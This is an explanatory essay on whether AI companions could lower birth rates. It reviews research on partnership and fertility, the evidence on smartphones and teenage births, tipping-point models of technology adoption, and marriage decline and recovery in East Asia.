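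This account explains differences between countries better than it explains the latest decline. The Nordic countries have long had generous family policies and relatively equal sharing of care, but their birth rates fell sharply in the 2010s. In *Less Partnering, Less Children, or Both?*, a study of Finland, Hellstrand, Nisén and Myrskylä (2022) see no major change in policy and no sign that equality within families weakened over that decade. Fernández and colleagues likewise found that growing conflict between work and family contributed only slightly to the fall in intended births.

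Children can also become more expensive because parents compete. Becker and later economists described a trade-off between how many children parents have and how much they invest in each. Mahler, Tertilt and Yum (2025) add that parents compare their children's education with other children's. If one family hires a tutor, others feel they must do the same. Every family then spends more on each child, has fewer children and gains little advantage over the others. This competition raises p and t in the budget constraint.

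Uncertainty gives people a reason to put off having a child, because they can't undo the decision. *The Economics of Childlessness* (Baudin, de la Croix and Gobbi, 2026) points out that waiting can be sensible each year and still leave someone childless, since fertility declines with age. It cites an estimate that falling economic uncertainty accounts for about two-thirds of the rise in family size during the American baby boom, from 2.25 children for women born in 1910 to 3.13 for those born in 1933. The same research found a weaker effect on recent generations, who have better safety nets. In the Nordic countries, births kept falling after the economy recovered from the recession. Some demographers respond that people's worries about the future can outlast a recession, but those worries are harder to measure than unemployment.

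Another possibility is that more people who want children are unable to have them. *What's Behind Declining Birth Rates in the US* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, identifies growing medical difficulty in conceiving and bearing children among every generation of American women since the baby boomers. It also finds changing priorities, mainly in Generation Z.

### Fewer couples, or fewer children in each?

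An AI partner could reduce births most directly by keeping people from forming couples. How much that could matter depends partly on the partnership margin, the part of a change in births that comes from fewer people forming couples. Most of the rest comes from couples having fewer children. Geruso and Spears found that both childlessness and smaller families have lowered birth rates across generations, but the balance between fewer couples and fewer births per couple varies by country.

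Hudson and Moscoso Boedo used US survey data on adults aged 25 to 44. Between 2003 and 2024, the share who were married fell from 64 to 54 per cent, and the average number of children living with each married adult fell from 1.66 to 1.55. They attribute 70 per cent of the fall in children per adult to fewer marriages and 30 per cent to fewer children within marriage. This split roughly follows from those figures. The ten-point fall in the share married, at about 1.6 children per married adult, removes 0.16 children per adult. The fall of 0.11 children per married adult, with about 59 per cent of adults married, removes another 0.065.

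However, the 70 per cent figure overstates how much of the decline is due to people not having a partner. The share of adults who were married fell by 10 points, but the share with no partner rose by 6, from 29 to 35 per cent. The other 4 points must be people who live with a partner without being married. If only the 6 points count as lost partnerships, they account for closer to 43 per cent of the decline.

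In Finland, most of the decline came from couples not having a first child. Hellstrand and colleagues used registers covering the whole population to calculate how often childless people moved in together, married, separated or had a baby. They simulated what would have happened if each of these rates had stayed at its 2010 level. The expected share of women who ever have a child fell from 78.6 per cent at 2010 rates to 68.1 per cent at 2018 rates.

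| Change among Finnish women, 2010–2018 | Share of the decline in first births |
|---|---|
| Fewer first births among cohabiting women | 42% |
| Fewer first births among married women | 13% |
| Fewer single women having a baby and moving in with a partner within about a year | 17% |
| Fewer births to women who stayed single | 4% |
| Fewer cohabiting or single women marrying | 19% |
| Fewer single women moving in with a partner | 2% |
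| More separations | 6% |

The parts add up to slightly more than 100 per cent because they interact. Hellstrand and colleagues group the first four parts as lower fertility within unions, which explains about three-quarters of the decline, although a few of these women had no partner. Even the 19 per cent linked to marriage mostly concerns people who already lived together. Some may have put off marrying because they did not want a child, in which case the fall in births caused the fall in marriages. Fewer couples moving in together and more couples separating account for only about 8 per cent between them.

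Figures that Baudin and colleagues compiled for both countries also suggest that a lack of partners was not the main cause. They calculated the share of women who would never have a child if a given year's first-birth rates applied throughout their lives. In the United States, this share rose from 14 per cent in 2010 to 24 per cent in 2023. In Finland, it rose from 21 per cent in 2010 to 36 per cent in 2024. Yet between 2010 and 2020, the share of women aged 25 to 39 who were married or living with a partner fell by only 2 percentage points in each country. Delayed births exaggerate the rise in childlessness, but that rise is much larger than the fall in partnership.

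Changes in partnership may be playing a growing part in the decline in births, even in Finland. *Partnership dynamics and entry into parenthood* (Rahnu and Jalovaara, 2023) found that Finns born in the early 1990s were the first to delay moving in with a partner. Among women born in that decade who did live with a partner, separation had become more likely than a first birth. Couples also matter more in South Korea, where their part in the decline has changed from one generation to the next.

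### Where AI companions would enter the model

Baudin and colleagues model the decision to form a couple together with the decision to have children. A couple forms only if both people prefer it to staying single, so an AI companion that makes single life more pleasant could prevent a relationship even if only one of them uses it. Baudin and colleagues connect this idea to the social scientist Alice Evans's argument that games, streaming and online company have made solitude more comfortable and weakened the incentive to look for a partner. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde accepts that such distractions may contribute, but gives more weight to housing costs, unequal gender norms and competition over education and status.

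An AI companion does not replace everything a partner provides. Two people who live together can share the rent and look after each other when one loses a job. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo assume that digital technology can provide company, stimulation and a sense of being valued, but not practical cooperation, physical attachment or the chance to have a child. AI companions may provide more emotional support than the phones in their model. They could prevent many relationships if people choose partners mainly for that support, but the effect would be smaller if people choose partners mainly to share a home and raise children.

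Companions could also affect people who already have partners. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo treat the depth of a relationship as a stock that fades unless people keep investing time in it:

D(now) = (1 − δ) × D(before) + h

D is the depth of a relationship, δ is the fraction of depth that fades in each period, and h is the time people put in. The chance of a birth in each period is 1 − e^(−D/κ), where κ sets how much depth people need before a birth becomes likely. If evenings with an AI companion permanently reduce h by a fifth, depth eventually falls by a fifth too. For a close couple with D/κ = 3, the chance of a birth falls from 95 to 91 per cent. For a weaker couple with D/κ = 1, it falls from 63 to 55 per cent. If time with a companion replaced the couple's time together rather than television, it would therefore do most harm to relationships that were already shallow.

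An AI companion could lower births within couples without harming their relationship by making free time more enjoyable, as in the example of the couple who stopped at one child. This effect would matter in a country like Finland, where most of the recent decline came from couples who lived together. It would also depend on the assumption about how quickly people tire of leisure, since after an hour with a companion some people might want another hour and others might be content to do chores.

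Three numbers are enough for a rough estimate of how far AI companions could lower births by replacing couples. Suppose that 10 per cent of women use an AI companion as a long-term romantic partner, that a fifth of them would otherwise have formed a lasting couple with a man, and that such a couple would have had 1.5 more children than a woman who stays single. The average number of children per woman would fall by 0.10 × 0.20 × 1.5 = 0.03, or about 2 per cent of the current US rate of 1.62. If 30 per cent of women used a companion this way and half of them would otherwise have formed a couple, the fall would be 0.225, or about 14 per cent. The three inputs are invented in both cases. Surveys of companion use can help with the first, but the second requires knowing what users would have done without a companion.

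The estimates leave out women who stay single because the men they might have met have AI partners. They also leave out the influence people have on one another. Kearney and Levine cite a study which found that workers have fewer children when their colleagues do. If each lost birth led to another 0.25 lost births, and so on, the first estimate would rise from 0.03 to 0.04 children per woman, and the second from 0.225 to 0.3.

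## Did smartphones and earlier media lower birth rates?

The studies of AI companions do not measure births, so the nearest evidence comes from earlier technologies that competed with human company. Smartphones are the best example because they spread quickly, and early enough for economists to count the births that followed. Economists have also studied television, home internet and video games. Some of their results suggest that these technologies lowered birth rates, and others suggest that they raised them.

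### Television, broadband and video games

In Brazil, the Globo television network broadcast soap operas whose heroines mostly had one child or none. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) found that women had fewer children in areas that Globo's signal reached. *The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) found that births also fell when cable television came to Indian villages, and that women there became more independent. In both countries, television probably lowered birth rates mainly by showing viewers another way to live, and much less by keeping them apart.

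In Germany, however, Francesco Billari, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella (2019), in *Does broadband Internet affect fertility?*, found that home broadband raised births among highly educated women aged 25 and over. It also made women more likely to work from home or part-time, which may have helped them combine a job with a child.

Video games are closer to AI companions, because people play them for pleasure in time they could spend with others. Mark Aguiar and colleagues found that young American men spent 99 more hours a year on games and other recreational computing in 2012–2015 than in 2004–2007. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo report that this increase made up about three-quarters of the growth in the men's leisure time. But Aguiar and colleagues were trying to explain why young men worked less, and they did not study births.

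In a model of Japan by the economist Yanagimoto, which Hudson and Moscoso Boedo also describe, single people get more out of digital leisure than couples do, because couples have to compromise over how they spend their time. This difference accounts for 21 per cent of the fall in marriage and 73 per cent of the fall in births in the model. These results come from a simulation, so they depend on its assumptions about what people enjoy.

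### AT&T's iPhone monopoly

From June 2007 until February 2011, Americans who wanted an iPhone had to be AT&T customers, and the phone was of little use where AT&T had no fast mobile network. Myers and Hooper (2026), in *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, used this monopoly to estimate the iPhone's effect on births. They compared 914 counties where AT&T's network reached more than 90 per cent of people with 1,399 where it reached fewer than 10 per cent, and left out the 794 in between. Because pregnancy lasts nine months, the iPhone could not have affected births before 2008.

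Between 2007 and 2011, the teenage birth rate fell by 26.0 per cent in the counties with near-complete coverage and by 13.8 per cent in those with almost none. The iPhone may not explain that gap. On average, 66 per cent of people in the covered counties lived in urban areas, compared with 28 per cent in the others, and births in cities might have fallen faster anyway. Myers and Hooper used two methods to make the comparison fairer:

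- **Entropy balancing** gives more weight to the uncovered counties that most resemble covered ones. The weights make the two groups match, on average, in their Black, Hispanic and urban shares and their Republican vote.
- **Synthetic difference-in-differences** gives more weight to uncovered counties whose birth rates moved in parallel with those of covered counties before the iPhone. It treats any gap that opens later as the iPhone's effect.

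| Women's age | Fall in births, entropy balancing | Fall in births, synthetic difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| 20–24 | 3.2% | 6.6% |
| 25–29 | 1.0% (not significant) | 1.3% |
| 30–34 | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| 35–39 | 1.4% (not significant) | 1.3% |
| 40–44 | 6.4% (not significant) | 2.5% |

For young women, one estimate is about twice the other. Their births in covered counties had begun to fall relative to the balanced control group in 2006, a year before the iPhone went on sale, and the two methods treat that earlier fall differently. Myers and Hooper trust the larger estimates more. They found similar effects for white and Hispanic women but none for Black women, and they have no firm explanation for the difference.

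Each iPhone would have needed a large effect to produce these numbers. In May 2011, about 12 per cent of women and 13 per cent of men aged 20 to 24 owned one. Myers and Hooper calculate that if couples in covered counties had paired up at random, 27 per cent of them would have included at least one iPhone owner. The larger estimate for this age group is a 10.1 per cent fall in births by 2011. If only those couples were affected, their births must have fallen by 10.1 ÷ 27, or about 37 per cent. The smaller estimate implies a 14 per cent fall. An iPhone could also affect people who did not own one, for example if their friends stopped organising parties, so the effect on each owner may have been smaller.

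### Looking for effects where there should be none

Myers and Hooper also ran placebo tests, which apply the same method to cases where the iPhone could not have mattered. In one set, they pretended that the iPhone had arrived between 2003 and 2006. Synthetic difference-in-differences mostly gave estimates near zero, as it should. Entropy balancing did badly. In five of the six age groups, its largest false effect was bigger than its estimate for the first year after the real launch.

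Another set of estimates used the networks of Verizon and Sprint, which had neither the iPhone nor Android phones until late 2009. Verizon's coverage made no difference to births among women under 25 in 2008 and 2009, but among women aged 25 to 39 it was associated with a fall of 3 to 5 per cent, compared with 1 to 4 per cent for AT&T's coverage. Sprint's coverage was associated with a 3 per cent fall at ages 20 to 24, nearly half the AT&T estimate. The paper's main text describes that Sprint result as null, but its appendix reports it as statistically significant.

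The later Sprint data fit the smartphone explanation better. Sprint began selling an Android phone in October 2009, so 2011 was the first full year of births it could have affected. That year, births to women under 25 were about 8 per cent lower in Sprint's counties than in comparable ones. Verizon's Android phone arrived at almost the same time, but the corresponding estimates were a statistically insignificant 3 per cent fall for teenagers and no fall for women aged 20 to 24.

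The most quoted result is that the iPhone explains 33 to 52 per cent of the fall in the general fertility rate (births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44) between 2007 and 2011. The rate fell by 6.2, of which Myers and Hooper attribute 2.1 to 3.2 to the iPhone. Among women under 30, they attribute only 20 to 35 per cent of the decline to it. The overall share is higher because births to women over 30 rose slightly and, by the same estimates, would have risen more without the iPhone.

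The Verizon test went wrong at those ages, and Myers and Hooper advise caution about them. Women aged 30 to 44 make up about half of the 15-to-44 group, so leaving out the effect on them would remove roughly 0.7 to 0.9 from the iPhone's part of the decline and reduce its share to between about 23 and 37 per cent.

### Dowd's objections

In *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?* (2026), the demographer Jennifer Dowd doubts that even the smaller figures measure the iPhone's effect. She points out that coverage was far from random because AT&T built its network where it expected to make money. Median household income was about $74,000 in the covered counties and $56,300 in the others. Few uncovered counties resembled the covered ones, so after entropy balancing the control group provided only as much statistical information as 77 counties.

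Dowd's main worry is the recession, which began in December 2007. The housing crash hit urban areas especially hard, and those areas also had the best AT&T coverage. If births fell further there because people had lost homes or jobs, the fall would look like an effect of the iPhone under both methods. Myers and Hooper did control for unemployment, poverty, income and house prices, but Dowd answers that the same economic shock may reduce births more in a rich city than in a farming county, which these controls would not capture. The false launch dates can't rule this out because they all fall before the recession.

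The timing also fits the iPhone explanation poorly. The first iPhone cost $499, plus at least $59.99 a month for two years, and had no app store until July 2008. Instagram did not appear until October 2010. Synthetic difference-in-differences estimates show a sizeable drop in teenage births as early as 2008, and many of those babies would have been conceived in 2007. Dowd finds it hard to believe that so few phones, with so few uses, changed teenagers' lives that quickly. The effect was also about as large for married women (3.9 per cent) as for unmarried women (4.3 per cent), which is surprising if the iPhone lowered births mainly by keeping young people from meeting.

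As a further test, Dowd proposes applying the same method to outcomes that the iPhone should not affect, such as foreclosures or drug overdoses. If AT&T's coverage also predicted those, it would probably be a proxy for the recession or some other difference between urban and rural areas. A result specific to births would make the iPhone explanation much more convincing. Without that test, the study shows that births fell faster where AT&T had coverage, but leaves considerable doubt about why.

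### Teenage births around the world

The recession is a weaker explanation for what happened in other countries. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026), in *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era*, examined teenage birth rates in 128 countries. Across 19 high-income countries, the median annual decline grew from 0.3 per cent in 2007 to 5.7 per cent in 2010. The decline sped up similarly in Australia, even though it avoided the recession. Smartphones fit this timing, but so would anything else that spread around the world in those years, including social media on ordinary computers. The paper uses the iPhone only as a marker for this wider digital change.

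Hudson and Moscoso Boedo used terrain to separate the effect of digital networks from other influences on teenage births. Cables and phone masts cost more to install in rugged country, so hilly counties in the United States got worse coverage. If hills affect teenage births only by slowing the network's arrival, comparing hilly and flat counties reveals the network's effect. Economists call a variable used this way an instrument. The researchers first predicted each county's coverage from its terrain, then checked whether teenage births fell further where predicted coverage was higher. They controlled for state, race, education, population, land area and the birth rate in 2003.

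Across 3,084 counties, teenage births fell about 10 percentage points more between 2003 and 2018 where 4G coverage was 10 percentage points higher. For home broadband, the difference was about 19 points.

The method assumes that hills affect birth rates only through the network, which is hard to defend because rugged counties are also poorer. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo chose not to control for income. They argue that fast internet may itself raise incomes, so the control would remove part of the effect they want to measure. That argument is reasonable, but the size of the 4G estimate depends heavily on it, because controlling for income shrinks the estimate by about 65 per cent.

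Another method in the same paper gives a much smaller estimate. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo tracked births within each county as its broadband improved, rather than comparing counties with one another. By this method, the typical improvement of 55 percentage points implied a 4.6 per cent fall in teenage births. The terrain estimate would imply a fall of about 65 per cent for the same improvement, and the actual fall was about 70 per cent. The within-county method removes any change that happened everywhere at once, so it would miss a nationwide move of teenagers onto their phones. Even so, the two estimates are so far apart that neither gives a reliable figure for the contribution of smartphones.

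In England, where contraception is free, pregnancies among girls under 18 fell by 69 per cent between 2007 and 2020. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo found larger falls in areas with better 4G coverage, though they had to estimate coverage for the years before 2017. Because the fall also happened in England, American health policy is unlikely to have caused the worldwide decline.

### Less time together, or better contraception?

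These results are relevant to AI companions only if phones lowered births by replacing time spent with other people. Time diaries offer some support for this explanation. Between 2003 and 2019, American teenagers' face-to-face socialising fell from 68 to 38 minutes a day, according to Hudson and Moscoso Boedo. Participation in school sports teams barely changed, so the lost time was mainly unsupervised.

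Survey evidence on whether teenagers had less sex is mixed. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo use a survey of high-school students in which the share who were sexually active fell from 35 per cent in 2007 to 27 per cent in 2019. But Myers and Hooper use a national household survey in which the share of women aged 15 to 19 who had had sex in the past month was 24 per cent in 2002 and 25 per cent in 2017–2019. Over the same period, the share who had used contraception the last time they had sex rose from 84 to 94 per cent. Dowd cites research that attributes the fall in teenage births between 2007 and 2012 more to better contraception than to less sex. If phones contributed by making it easier to find out about contraception, that is not evidence about whether substitutes for company lower birth rates.

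Hudson and Moscoso Boedo try to rule out the contraceptive explanation by applying their terrain method to teenage suicide. They find that 10 extra percentage points of 4G coverage were associated with about 3 to 4 more suicides per 100,000 teenagers, compared with an average of 13.9. Isolation could cause this increase, but easier access to contraception could not. Other differences between hilly and flat counties could also affect suicide, so the result has the same weakness as the one for births.

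Pornography is the digital product most like an AI girlfriend, because it can take the place of sex with a partner. Google searches for "porn" in the United States more than doubled between 2007 and 2011. Among Americans aged 30 to 34, the share who had watched an X-rated film in the past year rose from 30 per cent in 2000 to 52 per cent in 2018. Myers and Hooper present these figures only as national trends, which cannot show whether pornography replaced partners. Dowd adds that people could already watch pornography on home computers, and that early mobile networks were too slow to stream video well.

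### Where the 43 per cent estimate comes from

*Wide and Shallow*, also by Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, extends the argument to adults, using the model in which births fall as people spend less time on close relationships. Digital technology lets people keep up many shallow ties in almost no time, while deep ones still take as much time as before. In the model, as phones become cheaper and better, people shift time from deep relationships to shallow ones and entertainment.

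The only external change in the model is the price of a phone, adjusted for quality and wages, which fell by about 96 per cent between 2007 and 2024. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo set five of the model's parameters to fit six facts about how Americans spent their time and how many children they had. The model almost exactly matches the fall in children per adult aged 25 to 44, from 1.305 in 2007 to 1.064 in 2024, which is not surprising with five adjustable parameters and only six facts to fit.

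The 43 per cent figure comes from rerunning the model with the price of phones frozen at its 2007 level. Children per adult then fall to 1.167 instead of 1.062. The difference, 0.105, is about 43 per cent of the actual decline of 0.241.

The 43 per cent is the effect of price falls after 2007 in a model where only phones and wages change. The paper's introduction leaves the other 57 per cent to other causes, but the model doesn't include any, such as housing costs or careers. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much phones matter relative to other explanations. Births still fall in the frozen-price version because relationships are still wearing down in response to phones that became cheaper before 2007.

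The model predicts the size of the decline in other countries better than its timing. For the median of 38 rich countries, it predicts a 17.8 per cent fall in the TFR between 2007 and 2023, close to the actual 18.7 per cent. But it predicts a 16.1 per cent fall by 2019, when the actual fall was 8.9 per cent. The rate rose in six of the countries.

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo also used terrain to estimate the effect of 4G on marriage among women born between 1985 and 1995, who reached adulthood as the networks spread. They estimated that going from no coverage to full coverage between the ages of 18 and 25 lowered the share who had ever married by 34 percentage points. By comparison, the share of all Americans who had never married by 40 rose by 19 points between 1980 and 2021. An effect nearly twice that size from mobile coverage alone suggests that the terrain measure also reflects other differences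 between places.

### Would AI companions have a tipping point?

The paper on teenagers also suggests why births began to fall so abruptly when phones had been getting cheaper for years. Teenagers want to be where their friends are. Once enough of them are on their phones, the rest have little reason to go out, so they switch to their phones too.

Suppose that a teenager can spend an afternoon either out with friends or on the phone, and that m is the share of the group who are on their phones. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo give the two choices these values:

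- Going out is worth α(1 − m) + θ. Here α is the value of having everyone else there, and θ is how much this particular teenager likes going out.
- The phone is worth β + δm − p. Here β is its basic appeal, δ is the extra value of having everyone else online, and p is its price.

The teenager chooses the phone if it is worth at least as much as going out. Rearranging the two expressions gives the condition:

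θ ≤ β − p − α + (δ + α)m

The right-hand side is a cutoff, and everyone whose liking for going out is below it chooses the phone. When another 1 per cent of the group moves online, the cutoff rises by (δ + α) × 0.01. The number of people who then switch depends on f, the density of people with tastes close to the cutoff, so the next wave of switchers is (δ + α) × f per cent of the group.

If (δ + α) × f is less than 1, each wave is smaller than the one before, and the switching dies out. If it is more than 1, each wave is larger, and the switching feeds on itself. A tipping point therefore requires that the product exceed 1 at the place where tastes are most tightly bunched. Writing sup f for the highest value of the density, the condition is:

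(δ + α) × sup f > 1

Solving for stable outcomes gives the same result. If F(x) is the share of teenagers whose θ is below x, the group settles where m = F(β − p − α + (δ + α)m). The right-hand side rises with m at the rate (δ + α) × f. If that rate is always below 1, the equation has one solution at each price, and the solution moves smoothly as the price falls. If the rate exceeds 1 somewhere, the equation has three solutions at some prices: a stable one with few people on phones, a stable one with many, and an unstable one between them. When the price falls far enough, the low solution disappears and the group jumps to the high one.

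Hudson and Moscoso Boedo illustrate this with α = 1, δ = 2 and tastes that follow a logistic distribution (roughly bell-shaped) with a scale of 0.30. Its highest density is 1 ÷ (4 × 0.30), or 0.83, so the product is 3 × 0.83 = 2.5. With these values, the share on phones rises gradually to about 11 per cent and then jumps to more than 99 per cent. The values are examples and do not come from data.

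The condition can be extended to AI companions, although Hudson and Moscoso Boedo do not do this themselves. Unlike a messaging app, an AI companion works just as well if nobody else has one, so δ is close to 0. If the other values stay the same, the product falls to 1 × 0.83 = 0.83, and there is no tipping point.

| Case | α | δ | (δ + α) × sup f | Tipping point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones, with the paper's values | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | Yes |
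| Companions that need no network | 1 | 0 | 0.83 | No |
| Companions that are a little more appealing when others use them | 1 | 0.3 | 1.08 | Yes |
| Companions, when going out depends more on others | 1.5 | 0 | 1.25 | Yes |

Small changes in α or δ can change the answer. With δ at 0, any α above 1.2 restores the tipping point, and dating may well have a high α, since it is worth little if nobody else is looking for a partner. With α at 1, any δ above 0.2 also restores it. People might be embarrassed to have an AI girlfriend when few others do and comfortable once many do, which would have the same effect as a network. Nobody has measured α or δ for companions.

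A change without a tipping point can still be fast. In the second row of the table, raising a companion's appeal net of its price (β − p) from 0.4 to 0.6 would raise the share of people who choose it from 22 to 78 per cent. If people ignored one another's choices, an equal improvement around the midpoint would raise the share only from 42 to 58 per cent. A smooth change is easier to undo, because people would gradually return to one another if companions became less appealing. After a tipping point, a teenager who gives up the phone may find nobody to meet, so the whole group would have to change together.

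Companions could also lower births without peer effects. The model of adults in *Wide and Shallow* includes a network effect, but Hudson and Moscoso Boedo found that it made phones less than 2 per cent more valuable by 2024. Removing it hardly changed the predicted fall in births.

### How AI companions differ from smartphones

The largest falls in births since 2007 have been among women least likely to be planning a child. Between 2007 and 2024, US birth rates fell by 70 per cent at ages 15 to 19 and by 47 per cent at ages 20 to 24, but by only 7 per cent at ages 30 to 34, according to Myers and Hooper. At ages 35 to 39 they rose by 14 per cent. The decline has been sharpest in unintended births. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo assume in their model of teenagers that conceptions happen only when young people are together in person, so halving that time halves conceptions. Socialising less in person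 will not stop a couple in their thirties who want a baby from having one. AI companions could lower births at those ages only by changing whether people settle down or how many children they want.

Women also make up for some of the missing early births later in life. American women born in 1990 had had an average of 1.62 children by the age of 33, and Hudson and Moscoso Boedo calculate that they would have about 0.38 more at 2023 birth rates. That would bring their average to 2.00, compared with 2.16 for women born in 1975. This lasting fall of about 7 per cent would be far smaller than the fall in teenage births.

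Phones also help people meet partners. Among heterosexual American couples who met in 2017, 39 per cent met online. But when Tinder spread through American colleges, students had more casual sex and were no more likely to form long-term relationships, according to research that Hudson and Moscoso Boedo cite. An AI companion offers affection and attention without introducing the user to anyone, so an hour with one could do more to keep someone single than an hour on a phone did.

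But that hour may replace other screen time rather than time with people. Between 2003 and 2019, American teenagers' computer leisure grew by 74 minutes a day, while their television viewing fell by 80 minutes and their face-to-face socialising by 30. Much of the added computer time may therefore have replaced television. Someone who talks to an AI companion instead of watching videos alone doesn't spend any less time with other people.

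## What does very low fertility in East Asia show?

Fertility is called ultra-low when the total fertility rate stays below about 1.3 births per woman. South Korea's rate has been that low since 2001, and Taiwan, Singapore, Japan and China have since joined it. China limited most couples to one child until 2015, but fertility in the others fell this far without compulsion. People across the region marry less than they used to and seldom have children outside marriage, so it is a good place to study what happens to births when more people stay single.

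### How low, and since when

*The Increasing Importance of Changes in Nuptiality*, by Tan, Cui and Uchikoshi, uses UN data to follow four of these societies from 1970 to 2020. The table's rates for 1980 to 2010 were calculated from the change the paper reports for each decade, so the last digit may be slightly off.

| TFR | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
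| South Korea | 4.39 | 2.71 | 1.60 | 1.41 | 1.22 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Japan | 2.06 | 1.75 | 1.51 | 1.38 | 1.39 | 1.29 | 1.14 |
| Taiwan | 3.92 | 2.55 | 1.78 | 1.45 | 0.92 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| Singapore | 3.06 | 1.82 | 1.82 | 1.56 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

A Taiwanese planning official compared the 2025 national fertility rates in *今年台灣新生兒估跌破10萬人 生育率全球墊底* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社. Taiwan's rate was the lowest in the world in that comparison. World Bank figures in *Factors associated with future fertility intentions among Korean women of childbearing age* show that China's fertility rate fell from 6.1 in 1970 to 1.2 in 2022.

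Figures at ten-year intervals don't show exactly when fertility fell below 1.3 children per woman. It did so in South Korea in 2001 and in Taiwan and Singapore in 2003. Japan's rate dipped below 1.3 from 2003 to 2005, recovered a little, and fell below it again at the start of this decade, at about the same time as China's.

Official forecasts of births have often been too high. In 2024, Taiwan's planners expected births to stay above 100,000 a year until 2040, but they now expect about 94,000 in 2026. Japan recorded 671,236 births to its nationals in 2025, the fewest since records began in 1899, according to Japan Herald's *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025*. Only two years earlier, its population institute had not expected births to fall that low until around 2040. Births then rose by 0.4 per cent in the first half of 2026, the first such rise in 11 years, which Xinhua's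 *Births to Japanese nationals rise for 1st time in 11 years* (2026) attributes partly to more marriages in the previous two years.

Singapore had 29,864 births in 2025, compared with 55,725 in 1965 (Tan, *Singapore births fall to lowest since independence*, 2026). China's births fell from 10.62 million in 2021 to 7.92 million in 2025 (Global Times, *China records 7.92 million births in 2025 as birth rate declines*, 2026). They fell 17 per cent in 2025 alone, but some parents had probably had children a year earlier than they otherwise would have, because 2024 was a Year of the Dragon, which many Chinese parents consider lucky. Even so, births in 2024 and 2025 averaged 8.73 million a year, below the 9.02 million of 2023.

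### Fewer marriages, or fewer children in each?

In South Korea, only 4.7 per cent of births in 2023 were outside marriage, according to Yoo's *Tracking the decline of first marriage in South Korea*. *Socioeconomic differentials in fertility in South Korea* reports that the share was 1.9 per cent in 2014, when the average across the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) was about 40 per cent.

Korean women also marry much later than they used to. Their average age at first marriage rose from 24.9 in 1992 to 31.3 in 2022, according to N-IUSSP's *Rising childlessness in Korea*. *Marriage Intention among Korean Young Adults* reports that the share of women in their early thirties who were unmarried rose from 29.1 per cent in 2010 to 50.2 per cent in 2020. Some of these women will still marry, but N-IUSSP's *Not just later why marriage is disappearing in South Korea* concludes that fewer Koreans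 will ever marry and that the decline is greater among men.

Tan and colleagues calculated how much of the fall in births came from fewer marriages. For women of each age, they split the birth rate into two parts:

births ÷ women = (births ÷ married women) × (married women ÷ women)

Suppose that 60 per cent of women in their late twenties are married, and that there are 20 births a year for every 100 married women. That makes 12 births per 100 women. Ten years later, 40 per cent are married and there are 18 births per 100 married women, which makes 7.2 births per 100 women. Tan and colleagues divide up the loss of 4.8 births by multiplying the change in each factor by the average of the other. The fall in marriage accounts for 0.20 × 19 = 3.8 of the lost births, and the fall in births per married woman accounts for 2 × 0.50 = 1.0.

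In South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, the steep fall in fertility in the 1970s came mainly from married couples having fewer children. The decline in marriage mattered more from about 1980 in Singapore and Taiwan and from 1990 in South Korea. Since 2000, it has lowered South Korea's TFR about twice as much as the decline in births within marriage. In Japan, the decline in marriage accounted for most of the fall in every decade when the TFR fell. By contrast, about three-quarters of Finland's recent decline came from lower fertility within unions.

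Taiwan's TFR actually rose between 2010 and 2020. Births within marriage added 0.30 children per woman, but fewer marriages took away 0.12.

Data that follow Korean women by year of birth, instead of by calendar year, show that the reason for falling fertility has changed between generations. In the oldest generations, fertility fell because married women had fewer children and had them later. In the next ones, it fell because fewer women married. Among the youngest, born in the 1980s, fewer women are having children even when they marry. An AI companion that kept young Koreans from marrying would therefore add to a decline that is now also happening among married couples.

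This kind of arithmetic cannot explain why people stay single. Sociologists describe marriage in the region as a "marriage package", in which a wife takes on children, most of the housework and often the care of older parents. A woman who doesn't want children has little reason to accept the rest. If she stays single, the calculation counts the missing births as an effect of less marriage, although she would not have had children anyway.

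The couples who do marry may also be the ones who most want a child. *A decomposition of declining crude birth rate in South Korea* (2022) found that births within marriage raised the country's birth rate between 1990 and 2015, while the decline in marriage lowered it. It attributed part of the upward effect to timing, because people who marry late tend to have children soon afterwards.

### South Korea's recovery

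South Korea's TFR reached its lowest point, 0.72, in 2023. It rose to 0.75 in 2024 and 0.80 in 2025, and was 0.90 in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026). Births in the first nine months of 2026 were 14.3 per cent higher than a year earlier, the fastest nine-month rise since the series began in 1981.

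Births rose partly because Korea's baby boomers had many children between 1991 and 1995, and those children are now in their early to mid thirties, when Koreans most often start families. But having more women of that age cannot explain the rise in the total fertility rate (TFR), which depends on births per woman. The third-quarter TFR rose by 0.09 in a year, or about 11 per cent, so most of the increase in births came from women being more likely to have a baby.

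In *Demographic Decomposition of the Recent Rebound in Live Births and Its Implications*, Lee (2026) separated these causes for mothers aged 25 to 44. Births to these mothers rose by 8,499 between 2023 and 2024.

| Change between 2023 and 2024 | Effect on births |
|---|---|
| Higher birth rates among married women in their thirties | +14,465 |
| Higher birth rates among unmarried women | +2,679 |
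| More women aged 30–34 | +2,224 |
| Smaller share of women married | −8,532 |
| Fewer women in other age groups | −2,818 |

Small changes among married women outside their thirties make up the rest.

The table shows a loss from marriage even though weddings were increasing at the time and Lee considers them a cause of the recovery. This is possible because the table counts everyone who is married, including people who married long ago. The number of newlyweds, who are especially likely to have a baby, can rise while the share of women who are married falls.

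More weddings can raise the birth rate among married women even if newlyweds and longer-married couples are each no more likely to have a baby than before. Suppose that 50 of every 100 women are married, including 5 newlyweds. If 40 per cent of newlyweds and 10 per cent of other wives have a baby each year, there are 6.5 births, or 13 per 100 married women. If the next year only 49 women are married but 8 of them are newlyweds, there are 7.3 births, or 14.9 per 100 married women. Some of the 14,465 births in the table's first row may therefore be due to more weddings.

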